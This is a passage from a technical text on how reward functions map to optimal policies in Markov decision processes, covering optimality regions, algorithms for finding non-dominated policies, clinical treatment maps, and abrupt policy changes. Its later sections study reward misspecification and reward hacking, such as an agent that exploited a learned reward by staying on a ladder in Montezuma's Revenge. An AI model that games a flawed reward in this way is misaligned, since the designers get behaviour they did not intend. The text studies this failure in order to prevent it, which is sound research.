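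| Vase penalty $w$ | Plan | Regret under intended reward | STARC distance from intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Detour | 0 | 1.65 |
| 3 | Detour | 0 | 0.235 |
| 2.49 | Detour | 0 | 0.283 |
| 2.47 | Shortcut | 2.52 | 0.284 |
| 2 | Shortcut | 2.52 | 0.324 |

The STARC distance barely changes at the boundary where the robot starts breaking the vase, and it is largest for a reward function that leads to perfect behaviour. This happens because STARC bounds the loss from any switch between policies that doesn't lower the training reward, including switches between mediocre policies. With $w = 50$, a robot that takes the shortcut 12 per cent of the time and the detour otherwise earns the same as one that never moves. Under the intended reward, the first robot earns 5.28 more. If training stops early, a penalty of 50 could leave the designer with a robot that does nothing, even though the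 optimal plan is the right one.

The near-equal distances of 2.49 and 2.47 reflect the near-tie between the shortcut and the detour, which imperfect training could settle either way.

Grouping by behaviour directly tests whether a reward function belongs to the near-optimal reward set. However, each reward function needs its own training run, and a bad policy may come from either a bad reward function or a training algorithm that failed to optimise a good one. A good policy can also be misleading, as the last row of the PointMaze table shows.

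Measuring the distance between reward functions takes less compute than mapping them to behaviour, and it can reveal disagreements that don't show up in the current environment, but it is a poor substitute for the map. In the formation task, one of the flying tasks used by Bewley and colleagues, one version of the reward tree predicted the direction of preferences more accurately than the neural networks did, but the policies trained on it performed worse. Their median loss was 12 per cent of the performance gap between a policy trained on the true reward and a random policy, compared with 0 for the networks.

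A mapper can use a distance to accept some reward functions without training on them. For the robot, the regret under the intended reward is at most $\sqrt{2} \times 6.35$, or about 9, times the STARC distance. With a tolerance of 1, this bound guarantees that every penalty between about 4.1 and 5.8 belongs to the near-optimal reward set. But with $c = 0.5$, the set contains every penalty above about 2.48, so the mapper still has to find most of it by checking behaviour.

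## Computing the map exactly in a small problem

If the transition function is known and the number of states is modest, a complete map can be computed without testing reward functions one by one. For any deterministic policy, a finite list of linear inequalities describes all the reward functions that make it optimal. The lists for all deterministic policies together make up the map.

### When a policy stays optimal

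Take a deterministic policy $\pi$ and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return it collects from state $s$ onwards. Suppose the agent takes some other action $a$ in state $s$ once, then goes back to following $\pi$. This deviation doesn't pay if

$$R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \ \ge\ R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

If no single deviation increases the return in any state, $\pi$ is optimal. Shaping the reward with $V^\pi$ as the potential gives a quick proof. The average shaped reward for an action is the right side of the inequality minus the left, so it is 0 for every action that $\pi$ takes and at most 0 for every other action. The shaped return of $\pi$ is therefore 0, and no policy can do better. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so $\pi$ is also optimal under the original reward.

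Conversely, if a deviation is an improvement in some state, the agent can do better from that state by always making it. The inequalities are therefore exact when the agent might start anywhere. When it always starts in the same state, they can be slightly too strict, because they also rule out policies whose only mistakes are in states the agent never reaches.

The inequalities are linear in the reward because $V^\pi(s)$ is a return, and a return is reward times occupancy. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, write the whole list in closed form. Let $r_\pi$ be the vector of rewards for the actions $\pi$ takes, $r_a$ the vector of rewards for taking action $a$ in each state, and $T_\pi$ and $T_a$ the matching transition matrices. Since $V^\pi = (I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$, the condition for each action $a$ is

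$$r_a - r_\pi + \gamma\,(T_a - T_\pi)(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi \le 0.$$

Oh and Kim call this the reward optimality condition and derive it from a result in Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

With 64 states and 5 actions, each state has four alternatives to the policy's own action, so the list has 256 inequalities. Comparing $\pi$ with every other deterministic policy would take about $5\times10^{44}$. Even that comparison can leave out the infinitely many randomised policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the occupancy measures of deterministic policies are exactly the corners of the set of all occupancy measures. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, and a policy that does at least as well as every deterministic policy is optimal.

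Each inequality holds for the reward functions on one side of a flat boundary. The reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities form the policy's feasible reward set, which is called its optimality region when viewed as part of reward space. The region has flat sides and is convex, so a policy that is optimal for two reward functions is also optimal for any weighted average of them. Because the inequalities have no constant term, each region is a cone in the full space of reward tables, with its tip at the all-zero reward function, where all the regions meet.

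### The robot's map

The robot makes its only real choice at the starting point. If it plans to take the detour, its alternatives there are to take the shortcut or to wait one step before taking the detour. The shortcut is no better if $9 - w - 1.9c \le 7.29 - 3.439c$, which means $w \ge 1.71 + 1.539c$. Waiting multiplies the detour's return by 0.9, which is an improvement only if that return is negative, and this requires $c$ to exceed 2.12. The same calculation for the other plans completes the map. The shares in the table are for a box in which $c$ runs from 0 to 3 and $w$ from 0 to 8.

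| Plan | Optimal when | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | $w \ge 1.71 + 1.539c$ and $c \le 2.12$ | 41% |
| Shortcut | $w \le 1.71 + 1.539c$ and $w \le 9 - 1.9c$ | 45% |
| Stay | $w \ge 9 - 1.9c$ and $c \ge 2.12$ | 14% |

All three regions meet at $c = 2.12$, $w = 4.97$, where every plan has a return of 0. The slope of the boundary between shortcut and detour is the difference between their discounted move counts, $3.439 - 1.9 = 1.539$. When $c$ rises by 1, the detour's return falls by 1.539 more than the shortcut's, so the vase has to be worth that much more before the robot will go round it.

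Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, point out that the best achievable return is a piecewise linear and convex function of the reward. For the robot, it is the largest of $9 - w - 1.9c$, $7.29 - 3.439c$ and 0. Plotted as a height above the plane of $c$ and $w$, it forms a surface with three flat faces, one above each optimality region, and creases above the boundaries.

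Each share is a fraction of the box's area, and it is a probability only if the designer's errors are spread evenly over the box. Raising the box's upper limit on $w$ from 8 to 20 increases the detour's share from 41 to 59 per cent and reduces the shortcut's from 45 to 18, although the boundaries between the regions don't move.

### Assembling the near-optimal set

The near-optimal reward set combines the regions of all plans within the tolerance, excluding points where those plans tie with plans outside the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, the set includes only the detour's region. With a tolerance of 3, it also includes the shortcut's region and covers about 86 per cent of the box.

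This larger set isn't convex, so the average of two reward functions in it can fall outside it. At $c = 2$, $w = 8$ the robot takes the detour, and at $c = 3$, $w = 3$ it takes the shortcut, and both reward functions belong to the set. Halfway between them, at $c = 2.5$, $w = 5.5$, the shortcut would earn $-1.25$ and the detour $-1.31$, so the robot stays put, and its regret of 5.57 puts this reward function outside the set.

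### Moving in a straight line towards the intended reward

The near-optimal set does have the weaker property of being star-shaped around the intended reward $R^*$, which means that the line segment from any member to $R^*$ stays inside the set. This holds because return is linear in the reward, provided that the family of reward functions is convex and contains $R^*$.

Let $R$ be any training reward in the family, and move it part of the way towards the intended reward:

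$$R_\lambda = (1-\lambda)R + \lambda R^*, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

Let $\pi$ be optimal for $R$ and $\pi_\lambda$ for $R_\lambda$. Since $\pi_\lambda$ does at least as well as $\pi$ under $R_\lambda$,

$$(1-\lambda)J_R(\pi_\lambda) + \lambda J_{R^*}(\pi_\lambda) \ \ge\ (1-\lambda)J_R(\pi) + \lambda J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

But $\pi$ is optimal for $R$, so $J_R(\pi) \ge J_R(\pi_\lambda)$, and the first term on the right is at least as large as the first term on the left. The inequality can then hold only if

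$$J_{R^*}(\pi_\lambda) \ge J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

So the new optimal policy is at least as good as the old one by the designer's standard. The same argument works from any point further along the line, so regret never rises on the way. If there are ties, $\pi$ and $\pi_\lambda$ can be any of the optimal policies, so the worst policy that is optimal after the move is at least as good as the best one that was optimal before it.

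Suppose the designer starts with $c = 3$, $w = 3.5$ and gradually changes them to the intended $c = 0.5$, $w = 5$. The robot stays put for the first 6 per cent of this change, takes the shortcut until 53 per cent, and then takes the detour. Its regret falls from 5.57 to 2.52 and then to 0.

Regret never falls along a straight line out from the intended reward, so the line leaves the near-optimal set at most once. If it does leave, we can find the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. At $c = 0.5$, ten halvings of the interval from $w = 0$ to $w = 5$ locate the boundary at 2.48 to within 0.005. Each halving requires solving the decision problem once.

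The guarantee covers only straight lines to the intended reward. Correcting one weight at a time can make behaviour worse. At $c = 0$, $w = 2$, both weights are wrong, but the errors cancel out. The detour earns 7.29 and the shortcut 7, so the robot spares the vase. If the designer corrects only $c$, to 0.5, the shortcut earns more and the robot breaks the vase.

The proof also needs the intended reward to be in the family. Suppose the robot has a single dial that raises the penalty $c$ for each move while lowering the penalty $w$ for a breakage, so that $w = 18 - 5c$ with $c$ between 2 and 3. This family is a line segment, which is convex, but it doesn't contain the intended reward, $c = 0.5$, $w = 5$. The robot takes the detour up to $c = 2.12$, stays put from there to 2.90, and takes the shortcut above 2.90. With a tolerance of 3, the near-optimal set is in two separate pieces. A designer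 who starts at $c = 3$ and turns the dial towards the settings with no regret first makes the robot's behaviour worse, and might well turn back.

The guarantee weakens if training stops short of the optimum. If each policy is within $\delta$ of the best for its own training reward, the same steps show that the move can raise regret by at most $(2-\lambda)\delta/\lambda$. This bound is $3\delta$ for a move halfway to the intended reward and $199\delta$ for a move one per cent of the way. A small correction to the reward could therefore lead to a worse robot because the second training run went less well than the first.

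### Searching for missing policies

The robot has only three plans, so listing their regions is easy. A problem with 64 states and 5 actions has $5^{64}$ deterministic policies, but most of them are not optimal for any reward function in a small family. The hard part of computing the map is finding the non-dominated policies, those that are optimal for at least one reward function in the family.

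Regan and Boutilier worked on this because they wanted software to plan for a user whose preferences are only partly known. Each answer the user gives about the reward function adds a linear constraint, and the reward functions that satisfy them all form a convex region $\mathcal{R}$ with flat sides. They use the list of non-dominated policies to find a policy that minimizes the maximum regret over $\mathcal{R}$, but the same list can be used to compute the map.

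Their algorithm, πWitness, builds the list one policy at a time:

1. Pick any reward function in $\mathcal{R}$, find an optimal policy for it, and start the list with that policy.
2. Take a policy $\pi$ from the list, a state $s$ and an action $a$. Compute the occupancy measure $d^{\pi,s,a}$ of an agent that takes $a$ if it starts in $s$ and otherwise follows $\pi$.
3. Look for a witness, which is a reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ under which this small change beats every policy on the list. A linear program finds the witness with the largest advantage:

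$$\max_{R\in\mathcal{R},\ \delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle R,\ d^{\pi,s,a} - d^{\pi'}\rangle \ge \delta \ \text{ for every listed } \pi'.$$

4. If $\delta$ is positive, find an optimal policy for the witness, add it to the list, and repeat step 3. Otherwise, go on to the next change.
5. Stop after trying every change to every policy on the list without finding another witness.

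Trying single changes to the listed policies is enough to find every missing policy. If the list is incomplete, then under some reward function a missing policy beats every policy on the list. The best listed policy under that reward function is therefore not optimal, so some single change improves it, and the improved policy beats every policy on the list.

For the robot, the search starts at $c = 3$, $w = 8$, where the best plan is to stay. Changing to the shortcut has its largest advantage at $c = 0$, $w = 0$, where it earns 9, and solving the problem there adds the shortcut to the list. Changing to the detour then has its largest advantage at $c = 0$, $w = 8$, where it beats the better of the two listed plans by 6.29. This adds the detour to the list, and no further witness exists.

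Each policy on the list adds a constraint to the linear program, so the search slows as the list grows. The length of the list depended mainly on the number of free weights in the reward function. In random problems whose reward was the sum of two attributes, the average number of non-dominated policies rose only from 3.5 to 11.3 as the number of states went from 4 to 64. Regan and Boutilier then fixed the number of states at 64 and varied the dimension of the reward, with 20 random problems for each setting.

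| Reward dimension | Non-dominated policies (average) | Run time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The counts vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 5,514 policies in the last row. With a full table, where the reward for every state and action can be set freely, some problems with at most seven states had more than a thousand non-dominated policies.

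### Crossing from region to region

Oh and Kim avoid the growing linear program by using the geometry of the map. The optimality regions fill the family of reward functions without gaps, so anyone who keeps crossing boundaries will eventually reach all of them. Their geometric traversal works as follows:

1. Pick a reward function, find an optimal policy for it, and write down the inequalities that bound the policy's region.
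2. For each inequality, use a linear program to look for a reward function in the family that violates it by a small amount and satisfies all the others. If there is one, it lies just across that boundary. If there isn't, the inequality doesn't form a side of the region.
3. Solve the decision problem at each reward function found this way. If the optimal policy is new, add it to the list.
4. Repeat for every policy on the list until no new ones turn up.

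Computing the robot's map takes two rounds. The first starts at $c = 0.5$, $w = 2$, in the shortcut's region. Violating $w \le 1.71 + 1.539c$ leads to the detour, and violating $w \le 9 - 1.9c$ leads to staying put. The second round checks the boundaries of those two regions, which lead only to plans already on the list.

No step gets slower as the list grows, so the total time is proportional to the number of non-dominated policies. On random problems, the traversal was typically several orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

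However, repeated structure can make the traversal fail. Suppose the robot starts in one of two identical rooms, each with its own vase. The inequalities for the two rooms then describe the same boundary, so it is impossible to violate one while satisfying the other. The linear program therefore finds no solution, and the traversal never crosses the boundary. An implementation has to merge such duplicates first. The search can also miss a region thinner than the small amount in step 2.

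Even the faster method has to visit every region, and there may be far too many. Oh and Kim's approximate version picks a random reward function and a random straight line through it. It calculates where the line leaves the current region in each direction, steps just across, solves the problem there, and continues until the line leaves the family. It then starts again with a new line. It finds the crossing points by solving only linear equations, so it needs no linear program to move between regions.

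The lines can miss whole regions. For the robot, the line $c = 0.5$ crosses the shortcut and detour regions but misses the staying-put region, while the line $w = 5$ crosses the detour and staying-put regions but misses the shortcut region. A region that occupies little of the family may take a long time to find.

Oh and Kim ran this version on five to ten random problems of each size, all with 5 actions. They stopped when the policies found so far were enough to compute the smallest possible worst-case regret to within 1 per cent.

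| States | Reward dimension | Non-dominated policies (average) | Found by random lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 14 | 0.3 seconds |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 164 | 4.0 seconds |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 457 | 26.2 seconds |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 842 | 32.5 seconds |

In the largest problems, πWitness took 243 seconds to get within 5 per cent, while random lines took 26. But πWitness needed only 72 policies, a tenth as many, because it first checks changes to the policies that had improved the list most.

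With 64 states and a reward dimension of 4, Regan and Boutilier found 10 non-dominated policies on average, while Oh and Kim found 10,697 using the same experimental set-up. Part of the explanation may be that the number of dimensions overstates how much freedom a reward function has. Regan and Boutilier's two-dimensional rewards assign one number to each value of a single yes-or-no attribute. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to both numbers or scaling both by a positive factor doesn't change which policy is best, so the best policy depends only on which number is larger. Apart from ties, there are at most two policies to find, and the average was 2.05.

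### Working from neighbouring policies

When the reward is a weighted sum of several objectives, the Pareto front gives another way to find the non-dominated policies. Each policy has a separate return on each objective, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The returns of all Pareto optimal policies form the front, and its corners are the returns of the policies that are non-dominated for positive weights.

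Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that for all but a vanishingly small share of transition functions and rewards, neighbouring corners come from policies that differ in a single state. They assume that the agent might start in any state. The two identical rooms are an exception, because the robot's choices in both flip at the same value of $w$.

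Their algorithm solves the decision problem once, for an arbitrary set of positive weights, to get a starting policy. It then evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state. With 64 states and 5 actions, there are 256 such policies. It discards any policy that another matches or beats on every objective, then builds the smallest convex shape containing the outcomes of the current policy and the remaining ones. It keeps the faces of this shape that are optimal for some set of positive weights, adds their corners to a queue, and repeats the process from each corner. The number of rounds equals the number of corners.

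Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, extend the geometry to agents that minimise a long-run average cost instead of a discounted sum. In their example, a sensor decides when to use energy to send an estimate to a distant receiver. Every corner of the front is a policy with a simple threshold for transmitting, so they can compute the exact front without solving any decision problems.

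A map of weights can fail to single out the designer's best policy. If transmitting twice as often more than doubles the wear on the hardware, the designer's overall cost is not a weighted sum of the objectives. The best policy may then be a random mixture whose outcome lies in the middle of a face. Any weights that make this mixture optimal also make the policies at the corners of its face optimal.

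### How much an incomplete list can hide

Regan and Boutilier concede in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that the full list of non-dominated policies is generally too large to be of much help, and they add and remove policies while the user is still answering questions. Their earlier experiments suggest that a short list is often enough for choosing a policy. With 256 states and a reward dimension of 6, the first 500 policies took under two hours to find and brought the error in worst-case regret below 2 per cent.

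A list that is good enough for choosing a policy can be useless as a map. Regan and Boutilier measure the quality of a short list by the most return an agent could lose, under any reward function, by having to choose from it. A map also needs to capture regret under the intended reward, which can be much larger. For example, with $c$ fixed at 0.5 and $w$ between 2.4 and 8, leaving the shortcut off the list lowers the return by at most 0.08, at $w = 2.4$. But the map then shows the robot taking the detour everywhere and omits the values of $w$ at which it breaks the vase, where regret under the intended reward is 2.52.

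For someone mapping reward functions, 842 policies out of 10,697 is therefore less reassuring than an error of 1 per cent suggests. The missing policies probably add little under the rewards that select them, but no one has checked how bad they are by the designer's standard.

### Treatment choices for every weighting of the outcomes

The methods so far assume that the mapper knows the transition function. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, work from clinical trial data instead. Their reward function is a weighted average of several health outcomes. For each treatment, they show the range of weights that would make it the best choice, rather than asking a patient for the weights and then recommending a treatment.

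With two outcomes, the reward depends on a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the weight the patient puts on the second outcome. At the last decision, the expected value of each treatment is a straight line in $\delta$. In the paper's example, four treatments score 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 on the first outcome and 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 on the second. The first treatment is best up to $\delta = 0.43$, the second from there to 0.75, and the third above that, so the fourth is never best.

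The algorithm works backwards to earlier decisions. The value of a treatment now is its immediate reward plus the average value of the best decisions later. This average bends at any weight where the best decision changes in some possible later state, and choosing the best treatment now can add more bends. The number of bends can grow exponentially with the number of remaining decisions, but the method tracks them all exactly. Because the trial has a limited number of patients and continuous measurements, Lizotte and colleagues estimate the values by regression. With three outcomes, they divide a triangle of possible weights into smaller triangles, and the value is linear on each one.

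The data came from CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Most patients started on one of five randomly assigned drugs and could later switch to another. Their options for switching depended on whether the first drug had failed to control symptoms or had caused unacceptable side effects. The outcomes, all expressed as percentiles, were symptoms, body mass index and quality of life at the end of the patient's time in the study.

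When the reward included only symptoms and body mass index, the best first treatment was olanzapine if only symptoms counted and ziprasidone if only body mass index did. Perphenazine and quetiapine were never best. For patients who had switched because of side effects, risperidone was best at intermediate weightings. For those whose first drug hadn't worked, clozapine was best unless body mass index was weighted very heavily.

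Adding quality of life had a limited effect on the choice of treatment. For patients who had switched because of side effects, once the weight on body mass index was fixed, the choice usually didn't depend on how the remaining weight was split between symptoms and quality of life. Lizotte and colleagues suggest this is because the two outcomes are closely associated. A doctor using the map for these patients could concentrate on weight gain rather than on how much symptoms matter relative to quality of life.

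They also show that the choice of units can distort a map. When they multiplied the body mass index score by 50, the same three drugs were best in the same order for the patients with side effects, but the regions for olanzapine and risperidone shrank to slivers near $\delta = 0$. A search over evenly spaced weights could have missed risperidone, but the exact method still found it.

The boundaries in these maps are exact only for the estimated values. Lizotte and colleagues didn't correct for missing data or calculate how uncertain the estimates were, so a patient whose weights lie near a boundary can't tell whether the recommended drug is really better. They suggest a doctor could treat such cases as near-ties and decide on other grounds, such as cost or how often the patient has to take the drug.

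Their maps also contain far more regions than distinct recommendations. The triangle for the first treatment divides into many small regions with different value functions, but the recommended drug is mostly the same in neighbouring regions because only a later decision changes between them. A large number of non-dominated policies can likewise overstate how much behaviour varies. Someone mapping rewards who cares about one decision, such as whether the robot breaks the vase, can merge all the regions in which that decision is the same.

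## Why a small change of reward can change behaviour abruptly

At $c = 0.5$, the robot takes the shortcut when the vase penalty is 2.47 and the detour when it is 2.49. The best return the robot can get under its training reward barely changes, from 5.58 to 5.57. But the return under the intended reward rises from 3.05 to 5.57, because the robot stops breaking the vase.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) explains such jumps by distinguishing the value of the best behaviour, which changes gradually with the reward, from the choice of behaviour, which may change abruptly. Xu wants to explain brittle behaviour in language models, but the theorems apply to Markov decision processes in general.

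### Values move smoothly and choices jump

Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ be the best return available to an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, under the reward function $R$. Suppose two reward functions differ by at most $d$ for every state and action, and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between their optimal values. The immediate rewards differ by at most $d$. What the agent can earn from the next step onwards differs by at most $\Delta$, and it counts at a weight of $\gamma$. Therefore

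$$\Delta \le d + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{d}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount of 0.9, changing the vase penalty by 0.02 changes the optimal values by at most 0.2. The robot's best return changes by about 0.01.

The set of optimal actions is only partly stable in this way. An action whose value is more than $2d/(1-\gamma)$ below the best can't become optimal, because its own value rises by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$ and the best value falls by at most the same amount. But an optimal action can suddenly stop being optimal. Where the shortcut and the detour tie, the slightest increase in $w$ removes the shortcut from the set and the slightest decrease removes the detour, so a robot that always picks one optimal plan must switch abruptly between them as $w$ passes through the tie.

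Xu proves that this happens at every tie between finitely many actions, whatever rule the agent uses to pick one of them. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ tie in some state and the rule picks $a_1$. The obvious proof would add a little reward to $a_2$, but that could also raise the value of $a_1$, if $a_1$ leads back to a state where the agent can take $a_2$. Xu avoids this problem by changing the optimal values first and working out the reward afterwards:

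1. Add a small $\eta$ to the optimal value of $a_2$ in that state, and nothing to the values of the actions it tied with. Call the new values $Q$.
2. Compute the reward function that has exactly these optimal values, by subtracting from each value the part that comes from later steps:

$$R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(S',a')\right].$$

3. Check the size of the change. The new reward differs from the old one by at most $(1+\gamma)\eta$ anywhere, yet $a_2$ is now the only optimal action.

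Since $\eta$ can be as small as we like, there are reward functions arbitrarily close to the original under which the agent must switch from $a_1$ to $a_2$. For the robot at the tie, the construction adds $\eta$ to the reward for setting off on the detour and subtracts $0.9\eta$ from the reward for waiting at the start. The subtraction is necessary because a robot that waits one step is still at the start, which is now worth $\eta$ more than under the original reward.

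Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent an abrupt change in behaviour. If $m$ actions tie and the agent picks each with probability $1/m$, the same small change of reward makes it pick one of them with probability 1. The total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of actions, is then $(m-1)/m$, or 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

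The optimal policy is stable away from ties. Xu proves that if every state has a single optimal action under a reward function and under all those close to it, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward. If the agent has a finite list of actions, this means the policy doesn't change at all, as happens inside each region of the robot's map. An agent with a continuous choice, such as a steering angle, could adjust gradually.

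Exact ties are rare among all possible reward tables, but many reward functions produce them by design. A reward based only on correctness gives every correct answer the same score, whatever its length or reasoning. Xu argues that such ties are common when developers train language models, and that a tiny extra reward then determines which kind of answer the model gives. A designer can use this deliberately, for example by adding a small penalty for length, which makes the shortest correct answer the only optimal one without changing which answers count as correct.

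### What a jump can cost

When the training penalty falls below $w = 2.48$, the robot switches to the shortcut and its return under the intended reward drops by 2.52. The drop is this large because the intended penalty is 5, so a training penalty at the boundary is already 2.52 too low. If the designer had instead intended a penalty of 2.49, a training penalty of 2.47 would still make the robot switch, but under her intended reward the shortcut would earn 5.56 and the detour 5.57, a loss of only 0.01.

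A standard bound makes this general. Suppose the training reward $R$ differs from the intended reward $R^*$ by at most $d$ for every state and action. Every policy has the same budget of $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted visits, so its returns under the two reward functions differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal for $R^*$ and $\hat\pi$ for $R$. The regret of $\hat\pi$ splits into three parts:

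$$\underbrace{J_{R^*}(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi^*)}_{\le\, d/(1-\gamma)} + \underbrace{J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi)}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{J_R(\hat\pi) - J_{R^*}(\hat\pi)}_{\le\, d/(1-\gamma)}.$$

The middle part can't be positive because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $R$. Therefore

$$\text{Reg}_{R^*}(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2d}{1-\gamma}.$$

Gleave and colleagues use a similar argument for their EPIC bound, but with an average error instead of the largest error, so their bound needs the extra factor $K$.

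The bound implies that, with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal reward set contains every reward function within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ of the intended one in every entry, so the intended reward never lies on the edge of the set. Many boundaries between optimality regions may pass close to the intended reward, but the policies on the far side of them are nearly as good under that reward. A jump in behaviour that lowers the return under the intended reward by $x$ requires an error of at least $x(1-\gamma)/2$ somewhere in the reward table.

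The bound can be very loose. With $w = 2.47$, the largest error in the robot's reward is 2.53, and the bound allows a regret of 50.6. It assumes that the error affects every step, while the robot breaks at most one vase. Rearranging the three parts gives an exact version:

$$\text{Reg}_{R^*}(\hat\pi) = \langle R^* - R,\ d^{\pi^*} - d^{\hat\pi}\rangle - \left(J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(\pi^*)\right).$$

The first term is the error multiplied by the difference in how often the two policies encounter it. For the robot, the error is 2.53 and the policies differ by one breakage, so the term is 2.53. The shortcut scores 0.01 higher than the detour under the training reward, and subtracting this gives a regret of 2.52.

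Other errors do almost as much damage as the bound allows. Suppose the training reward is 0.28 too high at every step on which the robot waits and 0.28 too low everywhere else, including the time after delivery. Over ten discounted visits, this raises the value of waiting by 2.8 and lowers the value of the detour from 5.57 to 2.77. The robot therefore never leaves the starting point, and its regret is 5.57, compared with a bound of 5.6. The largest error in the reward table must be at least about this size to change the robot's plan, so the margin of the intended reward, measured by the largest error in any entry, is about 0.28.

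With a discount of 0.99, each policy's discounted visits sum to 100, and an error of the same kind needs to be only about 0.04 to keep the robot at the start. A small error can therefore do great harm if the agent can collect it repeatedly, whereas with a short horizon only a large error can.

Xu argues that abrupt changes in behaviour can matter even when they lose little return. A language model's users read its output, so a sudden change of style matters to them, whereas nobody minds how a chess program wins. But if users care about style, it belongs in the intended reward, and a training reward that omits it is wrong by as much as they care. Xu proves a related result. Suppose the full reward is the training reward plus a missing component, and the agent sometimes reaches a state where another action is equally good by the training reward but would do better on the missing component.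 The agent's policy is then not optimal for the full reward. The tie in the training reward allows the agent to choose the worse action, but the resulting loss comes entirely from the missing component.

### When a means earns reward as if it were an end

People often reward an agent for getting closer to a goal as well as for reaching it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that over a long horizon, even a slight reward for an intermediate step can make the agent behave as badly as possible.

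Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, which has a reward of 0, moving succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. If it succeeds, the agent reaches the instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a means and has a reward of $-1$. The agent can stay there indefinitely or move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward $M$, and then return to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, which corresponds to a discount factor approaching 1.

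If $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, so it averages $99/102 = 0.97$ per step. Suppose the training reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the instrumental goal, a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. An agent that stays there earns 5 per step, while one that keeps moving averages $105/102 = 1.03$. The agent therefore stays, and earns $-1$ per step under the intended reward, the worst possible average.

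Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as conflating reward with value. The value of a state, $V^*$, measures how much an agent that acts optimally can expect to gain, relative to its long-run average, by starting there. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. A training reward conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, up to scale and an added constant, it equals

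$$(1-\beta)R^* + \beta V^*.$$

They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation $\beta$, however slight, the optimal policy for the training reward earns $-1$ per step if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. Their proof uses $M > 9/\beta^2$ and $\epsilon < \beta/3$, but the failure can start at a much smaller $M$. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the instrumental goal is worth 97 more than the common state, so a $\beta$ of 0.03 raises its reward from $-1$ to 1.94. The agent stays at the instrumental goal once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.02.

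This doesn't contradict the regret bound. For average reward, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ drops out and the bound becomes $2d$ per step. If only the reward for the instrumental goal is wrong, it has to rise from $-1$ to 0.99 before the agent prefers to stay. That is an error of 1.99, and the resulting regret is 1.97. For any $M$ and $\epsilon$, the smallest such error that causes the failure is slightly larger than the resulting regret.

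The error is small only relative to $M$. The agent can collect $M$ about once in 102 steps, so a reward of 100 adds less than 1 to its average reward per step, while a reward of 5 collected on every step adds the full 5. To judge whether an error is small, a designer should therefore compare it with the differences in return between the policies the agent could follow, rather than with the largest reward in the table.

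Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it avoids this problem because later deductions cancel the bonuses. With $V^*$ as the potential, staying in place earns almost nothing extra when the discount is close to 1. Conflation keeps the reward for being close to the goal but omits the deductions. The same omission made the robot break the vase, because it kept its bonus for reaching the halfway point.

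Designers who learn rewards from human choices can make this mistake without noticing. In *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot in a grid that earns a reward only in one corner. A person comparing two short clips in which the robot doesn't reach the corner will prefer the one that ends closer to it. The standard learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards collected during the clips, which are zero in both, so it attributes the preference to a reward for being nearer to the corner.

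To work out how bad this can get, Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state. With unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, the standard method learns the value function itself, up to a constant, provided the comparisons link all the states. In the three-state example, an agent trained on the result stays at the instrumental goal whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$, which is only 1.01 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

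The best evidence outside the example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward, while the agent could stay on the ladder indefinitely.

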